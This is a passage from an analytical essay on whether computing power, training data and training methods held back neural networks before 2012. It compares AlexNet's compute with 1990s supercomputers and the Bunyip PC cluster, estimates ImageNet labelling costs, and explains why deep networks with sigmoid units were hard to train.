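| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The step from 2,000 to 4,000 units is a better test of the effect of size, because the largest network also had more accurate labels for its training sounds. That network was large for its day. With 8,000 hidden units and 28 numbers describing each frame, it would have had about 2.5 million weights, more than 130 times as many as NETtalk.

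In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) reported that errors kept falling as data and weights increased together, and said they were still surprised that such a simple system worked so well. When training time was limited, the best balance was about 25 training patterns per weight, where a pattern is one 16-millisecond step of speech. A network with too few weights can't use all the data, and one with too many can't be shown enough examples in the time available.

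The 142 hours contained 32 million patterns, only about 13 for each weight in the largest network, so by this rule the network had too little data. A network as large as AlexNet would have needed about 6,700 hours. The ratio comes from one design on one task, and AlexNet itself fell far short of it, with only one training picture for every 50 weights. But it suggests how much data a speech researcher in 1999 would have expected a much larger network to need.

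Ellis and Morgan also found diminishing returns from doubling the largest systems. An easier way to reduce errors was to combine the network with another recogniser the group already had, built on recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. In a fuller test, Ellis reports, the recurrent system had an error rate of 29.9 percent and the 8,000-unit network 29.7 percent. Combining the two lowered the rate to 25.4 percent, a slightly larger reduction than either doubling in the table had produced.

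### How much was computing to blame?

The estimates below roughly compare the three by how long each would have taken to train on LeCun's typical research workstation of the 1990s, which did about 10 million FLOP/s. They use six FLOP per weight for each example. The speech estimate assumes only one pass through the data, so the real figure would be higher.

| System | Weights | Examples, including repeats | Total FLOP | Time on the workstation |
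| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NETtalk, five passes through the dictionary | 28,000 | 720,000 letters | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | About 3 hours |
| Small ALVINN, one road | 3,994 | 20,000 pictures | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 48 seconds |
| Largest Broadcast News network, one pass | 2.5 million | 32 million patterns | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 18 months |

Limited computing power was an obstacle for NETtalk in 1987 but much less of one a few years later, when the twelve-day job took an afternoon. By then a larger network could do little better on the task, and decision trees did as well with less effort.

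Training speed limited ALVINN only because it had to learn while somebody drove. In *Applying Advanced Learning Algorithms to ALVINN*, Batavia, Pomerleau and Thorpe (1996) still called training time a problem when it was down to two minutes, and tried three faster methods. If Pomerleau had saved his pictures and trained overnight, even the van's computer could have done about 150 times as much training. That would have allowed, say, ten times the weights and fifteen times the pictures. It might well have produced one network for several kinds of road, though the training data would still have fallen far short of NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving. By 1995, RALPH was doing ALVINN's job on a PC.

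The cheque reader was already good enough for banks at its size, so a much larger network would have been worth building only for a harder task.

The remaining case, speech, best supports the argument from early successes. The Berkeley group had a hard task and a design that improved with size, and they scaled it up until they ran short of both computing and data. Training the largest network in 21 days took the equivalent of at least 26 of LeCun's workstations. Each doubling of the network and its data quadrupled the arithmetic and removed about a tenth of the errors. If that rate had continued, halving the errors would have taken six or seven more doublings, or roughly 14,000 hours of speech and 10,000 times the arithmetic. By Schmidhuber's rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the same budget would have bought that much arithmetic in about 2018.

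The wait turned out to be shorter. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes "tremendous improvements" from neural networks in the preceding years, yet finds the new systems quite similar to the long-standing ones. It attributes the improvements to more computing power, larger training sets and better ways of adjusting the weights. The Berkeley researchers were evidently largely right in 1999, but better training methods also helped shorten the wait.

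## Could computers of the 1990s have trained a modern-style network?

The typical research workstation LeCun used in the 1990s would have needed about 1,500 years to train AlexNet. But the decade's best supercomputers were thousands of times faster, and in 2000 three researchers in Australia trained a large neural network on a cluster of ordinary PCs. Whether either kind of machine was fast enough for AlexNet depends on how fast it did arithmetic and how quickly its processors could share results.

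### Estimating the training time

As with GPT-2 on BlueGene/L, the time in seconds is the training compute divided by the speed the machine can keep up.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing AI systems use, describes two ways to estimate a model's training compute in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One is to count the operations in the network. The other is to multiply the training time by the number of chips, their theoretical top speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice.

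OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies both methods to AlexNet. Passing one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Each multiply-add counts as two FLOP, and the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on one image takes about 4.5 billion FLOP. Training used 1.2 million images, each 90 times, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For the second method, AlexNet trained for five and a half days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If they ran at a third of that speed, as OpenAI assumes, they did about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

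The two results agree well, although a table in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* gives only about 2.7 × 10¹⁷. A factor of two doesn't matter much here, because the machines of the period differ by far more.

The rule of six FLOP per weight per example underestimates AlexNet's training compute by a factor of about twelve, because a convolutional layer reuses each weight many times per image. Counting connections instead of weights gives a better estimate for such networks.

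### The fastest machines of the decade

In June 1993 the fastest computer in the world was a CM-5 at Los Alamos (TOP500, *No 1. system in June 1993*). By November a Japanese machine, the Numerical Wind Tunnel, had overtaken it (TOP500, 1993). The leader in 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories (TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives its speed). Its successor, ASCI White, led the list from November 2000 to November 2001 (TOP500, *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*).

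TOP500 ranks computers by Linpack, a test of how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Supercomputers tend to do well on it, so it may overstate how fast they would train a network. OpenAI assumes that ordinary processors reach only 17 percent of their theoretical peak when they train networks. The table gives AlexNet's training time at the Linpack speed and at 17 percent of peak. A GFLOP/s is a billion floating-point operations per second.

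| Fastest machine | Processors | Linpack speed | AlexNet at Linpack speed | AlexNet at 17% of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CM-5, June 1993 | 1,024 | 59.7 GFLOP/s | 91 days | 244 days |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, November 1993 | 140 | 124 GFLOP/s | 44 days | 136 days |
| ASCI Red, November 1997 | 9,152 | 1,338 GFLOP/s | 4 days | 17 days |
| ASCI White, November 2000 | 8,192 | 4,900 GFLOP/s | 27 hours | 2.6 days |

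On arithmetic alone, a single machine could have trained AlexNet in 1993 by running nothing else for between six weeks and eight months. By 1997, training might have taken about as long as it did on two GPUs in 2012.

Both columns assume that all the processors can work at once, which is a much bigger assumption for the later machines. AlexNet updated its weights after every 128 images. The simplest way to divide this work is to give each processor some of the images, have it calculate the gradient (the rate at which the error changes with each weight), and add up the gradients. The Numerical Wind Tunnel, with 140 very fast processors, would have suited this method quite well. ASCI Red's processors were each about a sixth as fast, and 128 images would have occupied only one in 70 of them. To use the rest, a programmer would have had to split up the work on each image or process far more images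 per update.

Getting time on these machines would have been another problem. ASCI White, which had six terabytes of memory, far more than AlexNet needed, stood in a classified area at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to the Wikipedia article *ASCI White*, it cost $110 million, and the US government built it to simulate nuclear weapons after it stopped testing real ones. Spread over the roughly six years until the laboratory retired it, the purchase price comes to about $50,000 a day. One AlexNet run would therefore have used roughly $55,000 to $130,000 worth of machine time, which is a lot for an academic experiment, though very little for a nuclear weapons programme.

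### A large network on 196 Pentiums

The best direct evidence comes from the Australian National University, where Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards (2000) trained a network with 1.73 million weights on a cluster of PCs called Bunyip. They wrote that a typical network of the time had between 100 and 100,000 weights, and that much larger ones could often do better in areas with plenty of data, such as speech and face recognition. Their paper, *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, won a Gordon Bell prize, an award for high-performance computing, in the price-performance category.

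Bunyip had 98 PCs from a local manufacturer, each with two 550 MHz Pentium III processors, 384 MB of memory and three ordinary network cards. It cost $150,913, including about three weeks of labour. (The shelves, which had once belonged to a library, were on loan.)

Much of its speed came from software. Training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The researchers did this with a program called Emmerald, which made the processor work on four numbers at a time and kept the numbers it needed in fast memory near the processor. In tests, Emmerald was between 8 and 29 times faster than a simple program on the same chip. With the whole cluster to themselves, the researchers trained at 163.3 GFLOP/s, about three quarters of what 196 processors would do at Emmerald's best speed. The 17 percent column in the table may therefore be too pessimistic for people who tuned their software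 this carefully.

The network was trained to recognise printed Japanese characters. It had 400 inputs, one for each pixel of a 20 by 20 image, 480 hidden units, and 3,203 outputs, one for each character. The researchers bought 168,000 scanned characters and made altered copies by shifting, blurring, thickening and thinning them, which gave about 9.3 million training images. The longest run took 56 hours and 52 minutes and used 31.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. It averaged only 152 GFLOP/s because other people were also using the machine.

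The best version got 33 percent of characters wrong on 6,320 test images. Random guessing would get more than 99.9 percent wrong, but a 33 percent error rate is still too high to be of much use. Too little data seems to have been part of the problem. The error rate fell from 51 percent with 343,800 training images to 46 percent with 611,200 and 33 percent with 1.8 million. It was only 5 percent for the characters with the most examples, which made up 40 percent of the data. Some rare characters had just one or two original scans, and the altered copies didn't make up for that.

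The network's design was also a problem. It had only one hidden layer and no convolution, and it trained on squared error summed over all 3,203 outputs. For any image, all but one of those outputs should be off, so a network can greatly reduce this error by learning to keep nearly all of them off, without learning to identify the character.

The weight updates were even further from modern practice. Each processor worked through its own share of the images, and the cluster combined the gradients only after processing 80 percent of the training set. The program then tried several step sizes in the chosen direction. Computing one such gradient on the full set took around eight minutes, so the longest run had time for a few hundred at most. AlexNet updated its weights more than 9,000 times in every pass through its images.

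Aberdeen and colleagues updated the weights rarely, after a lot of computation, because their cheap hardware was slow to combine gradients from different processors. Even with a special routine they had written, this took 4.9 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds with the standard software. Because each processor calculated for several minutes between updates, the cluster lost only about one percent of its time. With small, frequent updates, it would have spent most of its time waiting for the network cables.

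A lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the result. Epoch AI estimates that a convolutional network from Schmidhuber's institute in Switzerland took 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train on four GPUs in 2011, slightly less than Bunyip used in its longest run eleven years earlier.

### AlexNet on the same cluster

Training AlexNet took about fifteen times as much arithmetic as that run. At 152 to 163 GFLOP/s, Bunyip would have taken about five weeks to train it, if convolutions ran as efficiently as the matrix operations in the Japanese network.

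Communication is a much bigger obstacle. The gradient for 1.73 million weights takes up 6.6 MB. AlexNet has 60 million weights, so at four bytes each its gradient takes up 240 MB, about 36 times as much. If the time needed to combine gradients grows in proportion, it rises from 4.9 seconds to about three minutes per update. At 128 images per update, 90 passes through 1.2 million images require about 840,000 updates, so the cluster would have spent more than four and a half years just combining gradients.

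Training would be faster with more images per update. With 8,192, AlexNet would need only about 13,000 updates, and combining the results would take about 27 days. Including the arithmetic, the run would take roughly two months. But a network that makes a sixty-fourth as many updates won't necessarily learn as well, and researchers didn't learn how to use such large batches until much later. OpenAI lists "huge batch sizes" among the advances of 2016 and 2017, and says that in the previous two years, diminishing returns from spreading examples over more chips had limited the value of bigger training runs.

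Memory was also too small. AlexNet's training method stores the weights, the gradient, and a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Each takes up 240 MB, for a total of 720 MB, which doesn't fit into a PC with 384 MB.

A time traveller could have got around both problems. Nearly all of AlexNet's weights are in its last three layers. The convolutional layers, which do most of the arithmetic, have only about 2.3 million. If a few PCs split the last three layers between them, and the others sent them only the results for each image, the cluster would have to combine about 9 MB of gradients per update. That would take about seven seconds, or ten weeks over all the updates. With 128 images per update and 194 processors, a third of the processors would sit idle, so the arithmetic would take longer. The whole run might take four or five months.

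Bunyip probably could have trained AlexNet by 2001, but only with the finished design, the images, and someone who knew how to divide the network up. Anyone who had the design but didn't know how to divide the network would have faced the wait of four and a half years, and might reasonably have concluded that training it was impossible.

Besides lowering the price of computation, GPUs avoided the need to send most of the numbers over a network, because a single card was so fast. By OpenAI's estimate, each of AlexNet's two GPUs sustained about 520 GFLOP/s, more than three times the speed of all 196 Pentiums combined.

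### Modern networks that needed less

AlexNet is a demanding test, because some important networks of the same period were far smaller. OpenAI estimates that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games, took 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train. Bunyip averaged about 0.83 GFLOP/s per processor. At that speed, one Pentium III in one of Bunyip's $1,282 PCs could have done DQN's arithmetic in about a month, with no need to combine gradients across a cluster. Training would have taken longer in practice, because the PC would also have had to run the games and keep DQN's store of a million recent screen images on its hard disk.

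The variational autoencoder, a network from 2013 that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data, needed even less computation. OpenAI estimates that training it took at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one of those processors could perform in less than a week.

A shortage of computing power can't be the direct reason nobody trained these two networks in 2000. It may be an indirect reason, if researchers needed to see deep networks succeed on larger problems before they would spend time on such ideas.

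### What the arithmetic cost

According to a University of Kentucky press release (2003) about a cheap cluster its researchers had built, supercomputers had cost about $1,000,000 per GFLOP/s a decade earlier, while the university's own clusters cost $640 per GFLOP/s in May 2000 and less than $84 in August 2003.

To do AlexNet's training arithmetic in 30 days, a machine has to sustain about 181 GFLOP/s. The table shows what that speed would have cost at each price. The last row uses Epoch AI's price of about $300 for the type of GPU AlexNet was trained on, and excludes the rest of the computer.

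| Date and machine | Price per GFLOP/s | Hardware for a 30-day AlexNet run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1990s, supercomputers | $1,000,000 | $181 million |
| 2000, Bunyip | $924 | $168,000 |
| May 2000, first Kentucky cluster | $640 | $116,000 |
| August 2003, second Kentucky cluster | $84 | $15,000 |
| 2012, one GPU | $0.60 | $300 |

The price fell about 12,000-fold in the ten years between the first and fourth rows, much faster than Schmidhuber's rule of ten times every five years. This is partly because buyers moved from supercomputers with expensive custom networks to machines like the Kentucky cluster, where connecting the PCs took less than 11 percent of the budget. The Kentucky price is also for arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Aberdeen and colleagues found 32 bits per number enough for neural networks, but most scientific users wanted 64. At 64 bits, the 2003 cluster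 cost about $211 per GFLOP/s.

The 2003 machine cost $39,454, and volunteers assembled it. At its benchmark speed, it could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in under 12 days. It used the same slow kind of network card as Bunyip, so it would have had much the same trouble combining gradients. Still, an ordinary research group could have afforded the raw arithmetic about nine years before AlexNet, whereas in 1993 it would have taken a national laboratory.

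According to a claim from an online forum, neural networks were affordable much earlier. The claim is that TD-Gammon took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to train and that a million FLOP/s (one MFLOP/s) cost $1 in 1970, so $10,000 worth of hardware could have trained it in about a day. Even with these figures, the arithmetic is wrong, because $10,000 would buy 10 billion FLOP/s, enough to finish the training in 33 minutes.

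The price is a more serious mistake. Aberdeen and colleagues won their prize in 2000 for paying about a dollar per MFLOP/s. In the early 1990s, supercomputers still cost about $1,000 per MFLOP/s. At that price, $10,000 would have bought 10 MFLOP/s, the speed of LeCun's workstation, and training would have taken 23 days. This fits the date of TD-Gammon, about 1992. In 1970 the same money would have bought far less.

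A better argument in the same discussion relies on special-purpose hardware. In 1962 the Stanford Research Institute built a learning machine that stored its weights in magnetic cores. A larger machine with 10,000 weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, would have done about 100 million operations a second and trained TD-Gammon in two or three days. But each weight would have needed its own circuit for the arithmetic of backpropagation, and the argument doesn't include the price of those circuits. It also assumes that someone in the 1960s would have known to build them.

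### How large a run was possible in 2012?

By 2012, hardware could have supported far larger training runs than researchers attempted. Epoch AI simulated how fast chips can calculate and exchange data when they train a network together, to estimate the largest run that AlexNet's type of GPU could have completed in three months while staying at more than 80 percent of the best speed the chips could sustain. The limit was 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's training compute and, according to Epoch AI, enough for a model as big as GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million GPUs and cost around $5 billion.

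The simulated run splits each layer's matrices among 512 GPUs, spreads the layers over 32 such groups in sequence, and runs 1,024 copies of this arrangement, each on different examples. This takes 16.8 million GPUs in total.

This is a limit on what the chips could have done, and is little guide to what anybody could have organised. The $5 billion covers only the GPUs, not the computers to hold them, the buildings or the electricity, and Epoch AI doesn't consider whether anyone could have bought 16 million of them. It had to guess some of the hardware values, including the communication delays between GPUs. The simulation also assumes modern knowledge of how to split up a neural network and how many examples an update can use.

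Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the chips of 2012 could have supported a run 200,000 times larger than AlexNet's. At early-1990s prices, the same $5 billion would have bought about 5,000 GFLOP/s, or forty Numerical Wind Tunnels. In three months, those machines could have done the arithmetic for about 80 AlexNets. The largest training run that money could buy in 1993 was therefore less than 100 times the size of AlexNet's, so hardware was a tight limit then, but it stopped being one well before 2012.

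Some people were already using that much computing for other methods. Epoch AI's data on cluster sizes include two language models from June 2007 that counted sequences of words instead of using neural networks. One took 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on 400 processors, and the other took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on 1,500. Both totals are higher than that of AlexNet, which came five years later.

They also fit the longer trend. OpenAI found that the compute used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and that periods of enthusiasm and disappointment in AI had little effect on this rate. If the compute used in Bunyip's longest run in 2000 had doubled every two years, it would have reached AlexNet's training compute in about 2008.

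### One run or a hundred

All these figures are for one successful run, but researchers also need computing time for the runs that fail. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only the final training run of each system, because papers rarely report the computing used in earlier experiments.

Developing the methods that AlexNet relied on also took computation. OpenAI estimates that a training run for the paper that introduced dropout, one of those methods, took four days on a single GPU and 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, well over a third of AlexNet's total. Bunyip would have needed two weeks to do the arithmetic for that one run.

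Nobody knows how many full-sized runs it took to develop AlexNet. The number may be modest, because researchers can test many ideas on smaller networks. If it was a hundred, the runs would have taken 12 years on the Numerical Wind Tunnel and 13 months on ASCI Red, with both machines running at Linpack speed. Bunyip would have needed nine years for the arithmetic, not counting the time to combine gradients. In 2012, a laboratory could have finished all hundred runs in eight weeks with ten pairs of GPUs, which would have cost about $6,000 in total.

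## Was there enough training data?

By 2003 an ordinary research group could have paid for the computation needed to train AlexNet, but nobody had yet collected the 1.2 million labelled photographs it was trained on. The largest labelled photo collections of the 2000s were much smaller. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives 9,000 images for Caltech 101, 30,000 for PASCAL VOC and 37,000 for LabelMe.

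The table compares the main datasets. The counts for Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC include test images.

| Date | Dataset | Labelled examples | Categories | Examples per category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Postal digits, Bell Labs | 7,291 | 10 | 730 |
| 1998 | MNIST digits | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| 1998 | Broadcast News speech, 142 hours | 32 million steps of 16 ms | 54 | 590,000 |
| 2000 | Japanese characters from CEDAR, a research centre in Buffalo | 168,000 | 3,203 | 52 |
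| 2004 | Caltech 101 | 9,000 | 101 | 90 |
| 2005–2012 | PASCAL VOC | 30,000 by the end | 20 | 1,500 |
| 2009 | ImageNet, first release | 3.2 million | 5,247 | 610 |
| 2010 | ImageNet contest, training set | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 2011 | ImageNet, full | 14 million | 22,000 | 640 |

Twelve years before the ImageNet contest, MNIST had five times as many examples per category. But no set of photographs before ImageNet had hundreds of examples for each of thousands of categories. The speech figure looks enormous partly because speech takes little work to label. A transcriber types the words and software works out which sound belongs to each time step, so an hour of recording yields 225,000 labels.

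### How Li's team built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started with a list of things to find pictures of. At Princeton she met Christiane Fellbaum, who according to Princeton Engineering had spent 20 years helping to build WordNet, a database of more than 145,000 English words. WordNet puts words with the same meaning, such as "German shepherd" and "Alsatian", into one entry and files that entry under a broader one, such as "dog". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for each of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries.

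The team next typed each entry's synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also ran queries with words added from the broader entry ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per category, most of them wrong. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reported that on average 26 percent of the candidates for a mammal showed that mammal, with 80 percent for the bottlenose dolphin and 1 percent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

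The team then hired people to pick out the good pictures through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that paid workers a few cents at a time for jobs computers couldn't do (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Each worker saw a definition and a page of candidates, and clicked on the pictures that matched. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query had already determined the label, and the workers only confirmed or rejected it. Some workers didn't read the definition, so the team added a quiz. Reading it mattered for entries like "keyboard", which in one of its WordNet meanings is a board with hooks for hanging keys.

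Several people voted on each picture. For every category, at least ten workers first judged a small sample, and the team used their votes to calculate how much to trust later votes. Two yes votes and no objections meant a 97 percent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Each remaining picture collected votes until the chance was high enough. Deng and colleagues had other people check 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy, and 99.7 percent of the labels were right.

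The work went fast once the team found Mechanical Turk. Li's slides list zero images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

### The earliest possible ImageNet

WordNet's creators described it in print in 1990. Google opened its image search in 2001, and a few years later Li used it to find pictures for Caltech 101 and checked them herself over a few months. Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005 (Kauffman, 2026, *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*). Someone who had used it from the start and worked as fast as Li's team could have had 3 million labelled images by mid-2006, about two and a half years before Li did.

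Building ImageNet earlier would have required paid staff. Li had planned to use Princeton students, until she worked out how long it would take. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, calculate that having three people check each of 10,000 candidate pictures for 40,000 categories, at two pictures a second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. For one person working 2,000 hours a year, it would take 83 years. That is far too much for a few students, but an office of 83 clerks could do it in a year.

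AlexNet also needed much less data than this. The contest's training set is less than a tenth the size of the full ImageNet, and Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most researchers still trained on about a million images.

The next table gives the estimated cost of having American clerks do the same checking in 1995. It assumes ten candidates for every good picture, the average Deng and colleagues cite for search engines, and three judgements per candidate. The rate of $12 an hour, including supervision and office space, is a guess. Half a second per judgement is Li's planning figure, 1.13 seconds is the labelling time given in *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), and three seconds allows for tired clerks.

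| Time per judgement | Contest training set (36 million judgements) | All of ImageNet (420 million judgements) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 5,000 hours, $60,000 | 58,000 hours, $700,000 |
| 1.13 seconds | 11,300 hours, $136,000 | 132,000 hours, $1.6 million |
| 3 seconds | 30,000 hours, $360,000 | 350,000 hours, $4.2 million |

Even with the slow clerks, labelling the contest set would have cost $360,000. In the early 1990s, hardware that could do AlexNet's arithmetic in a month cost about $181 million, 500 times as much. Labelling on Mechanical Turk cost even less than using clerks. *Neglected Free Lunch* reports a total of about $24,400 in payments to workers and Amazon for a new round of ImageNet labelling. Part of the saving came at the workers' expense. Kauffman, who relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, says the work was typically underpaid. But the clerk estimate suggests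 that labelling would not have been prohibitively expensive at ordinary wages.

Getting the pictures would have been the bigger problem in 1995, because there was no image search. A project would have had to scan photographs from agencies, newspapers and museums. If a scan cost $1 and half the scans were usable (both guesses), 1.2 million good pictures would have cost $2.4 million. The clerks would also have had to choose each label from 1,000 names, because there was no search query to indicate what a picture showed. At ten seconds a choice, with three clerks per picture, that would have added $240,000. The total is around $2.6 million, excluding any photographers' fees and the cost of finding rare subjects.

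Understanding AI says that collecting the images before Google and Mechanical Turk would have been "hugely expensive". This is true for a university laboratory, but nearly all of the expense would have been for pictures, and most of that cost disappeared once search engines could find them for free. From about 2001, a group with a few hundred thousand dollars could probably have made something like the contest set. It might have had to settle for more common categories, since fewer photographs were online then. Even in 2009, about a fifth of ImageNet's categories had very few pictures.

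### Who wanted a million pictures?

Fei-Fei Li recalls that before ImageNet, people did not believe in data and worked with tiny amounts of it. A few months into the project, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. She applied for federal grants and won none. In 2009, the conference accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster instead of a talk.

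The sceptics doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures, and the first results mostly supported them. Li's group tried standard methods on 9 million images in 10,000 categories, using half for training. The best accuracy was 6.4 percent, which was 640 times better than chance and, Li said, better than her group had expected, but far from useful. The most demanding method would have taken six years to train on a single processor. Support vector machines won the contest in both 2010 and 2011. Li thought the first winner was only slightly better than existing work, the second barely improved on the first, and she began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

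Li reported that in the 10,000-category experiment, nearest-neighbour methods, which label a picture by finding the most similar labelled ones, swapped rank with support vector machines as the number of categories grew. This should have worried the sceptics more, because a field that tested its methods on 20 or 100 categories could pick the wrong method without being able to tell.

Li wasn't trying to help neural networks. Her work on Caltech 101 had convinced her that vision algorithms did better with larger and more varied training sets, and she was impressed by the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. The recognition tests in the 2009 paper used nearest-neighbour methods. She was incredulous when she heard of AlexNet's result, because she and most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact". In a 2017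 retrospective, she and Deng listed the return of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes".

At least in vision, the demand for a large dataset therefore came before anyone had shown a method that benefited from one. None of Li's reasons depended on neural networks, and someone could have acted on similar reasons in 2001. But that demand was fragile. Li could continue for two years against her field's advice because Mechanical Turk had made the project just about affordable for one laboratory. In 1995 she would have needed a sponsor for $2.6 million, and any sponsor would have consulted the sceptics in her field.

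Speech researchers could justify large datasets more easily. The US government ran transcription tests and wanted better transcripts whichever method produced them, so hundreds of hours of labelled speech existed by the late 1990s. A paying customer can evidently create demand for data without believing in any particular method, but nobody was paying for software that could tell similar dog breeds apart.

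### Ways around the shortage

People who doubt that data was the limit can point to the archives of banks and post offices. Americans wrote tens of billions of cheques a year in the 1990s, and bank staff already keyed in the amounts to process them, so each cheque had a label for its handwritten amount. Post offices had a similar supply of addresses. A company with access to these archives had a practically unlimited supply of digits. A later section discusses how much the extra digits would have helped.

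In the 1990s there was enough data to train neural networks to read cheques, but far too little to train them to recognise a thousand kinds of object in snapshots. Cheque archives were no use for general image recognition, because even a billion cheques would contain only the same ten digits.

Researchers could also make more examples by altering the ones they had, as Pomerleau and Krizhevsky did. But altered copies vary only in ways a programmer knows how to imitate. A program can shift or mirror a photograph of a whippet, but it can't produce a photograph of a different whippet, seen from behind in the snow. The Australian group ran into the same limit with its rarest Japanese characters.

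Another option was to use search results without checking them. The Tiny Images collection of 2008 did this with 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, found by searching for WordNet's nouns. Deng and colleagues put the share of accurately labelled pictures at 10 to 25 percent. They also tested whether checking improved recognition, using the same nearest-neighbour method and 16 kinds of mammal to compare ImageNet's raw candidates with its checked pictures, both shrunk to that size. The checked pictures gave better recognition, and a method that used them at full resolution did substantially better again. This small test did not use neural networks, which may cope better with wrong labels, so it leaves open whether a network could have learned from raw search results in the early 2000s.

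A smaller dataset might have been enough to get the field's attention. Li and Deng cite a 2017 finding by Chen Sun and colleagues that performance on vision tasks rises by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in training data. If this also holds for smaller datasets, 120,000 photographs would have given much of the benefit at a tenth of the price. But the AlexNet paper reports that its network overfitted badly even with 1.2 million photographs. With a tenth as many, the network's lead over support vector machines might have vanished.

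The objection is strongest for language. When a program learns to predict the next word of a text, the text itself contains the right answer, so a shortage of labels cannot explain why language models arrived as late as 2018.

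## How much would today's training methods have helped then?

Another argument that the delay was avoidable is that the networks of the 2010s differ little from those of the 1980s. Most of the changes take only a few lines of code, so somebody could presumably have made them in 1990.

| Change | What it does | In print by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rectified linear units | Output the total input if it is positive and zero otherwise | 1969, by Schmidhuber's dating |
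| Cross-entropy loss | Measures error by the probability the network gave to the right answer | 1988 |
| Image shifts | Add slightly moved copies of each training picture | 1992 at the latest, for ALVINN |
| Scaled initial weights | Match the size of the first random weights to the size of the layers | 2010 |
| Dropout | Switches off random hidden units during training | 2012 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | 2015 |

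Half of the listed methods were in print by 1992. The rest are simple enough that researchers could have learned them in an afternoon, so the main question is how much anyone could have done with these methods on the computers and data of the day.

### Why deep networks would not train

Image shifts and dropout keep a network from memorising its examples. The other four changes mostly deal with the error signal, which tends to fade as it passes back through the layers.

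At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the connecting weights and by the slope of the squashing formula. The slope of the traditional formula, the sigmoid, is *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is its output, and it never exceeds 0.25. Ignoring the weights, one layer passes back at most a quarter of the signal, and ten layers pass back at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The lowest layers get almost no information about how to change.

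Using larger weights to keep gradients from fading also increases each unit's total input, which pushes its output towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. At *y* = 0.99 the slope is only 0.0099. Hochreiter described this fading in 1991, six years before he and Schmidhuber published the LSTM.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out how large the initial random weights should be. The usual practice was to draw them uniformly from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of units in the layer below, which gives them a variance of 1/(3*n*). If all layers have *n* units, each unit adds up *n* weighted signals in the backward pass, so the variance of the signal falls to a third at every layer and its typical size to 58 percent. Multiplying by the sigmoid's maximum slope of one quarter leaves about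 14 percent per layer, and about four billionths after ten layers.

Their remedy was to draw the starting weights from between −√6/√(*n* + *m*) and √6/√(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two layers that the weights connect. For equal layers this gives a variance of 1/*n*, and the signal keeps its size. With 1,000 units per layer, the range widens from ±0.032 to ±0.055, so the only change is that the starting weights are multiplied by 1.7. The method works best with a squashing formula whose slope is close to 1 in the middle, such as tanh, which runs from −1 to 1.

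Some earlier recipes for initial weights were much further off. *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi, 1996) followed a 1994 textbook and drew weights between −2.4/*F* and 2.4/*F*, where *F* is the number of connections into a unit. For a unit with 1,000 connections, that range is ±0.0024, and a layer of such units would pass back only about 4 percent of the signal. This did little harm in the paper's networks, which had one hidden layer, but it would have severely impaired training in a deep network.

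Glorot and Bengio tested their weights on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. In one task, the network had to identify which of nine combinations of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses appeared in a computer-drawn picture of one or two shapes. The other tasks used the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), and 90,000 tiny grey pictures from ImageNet, sorted into ten broad categories. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the networks got wrong.

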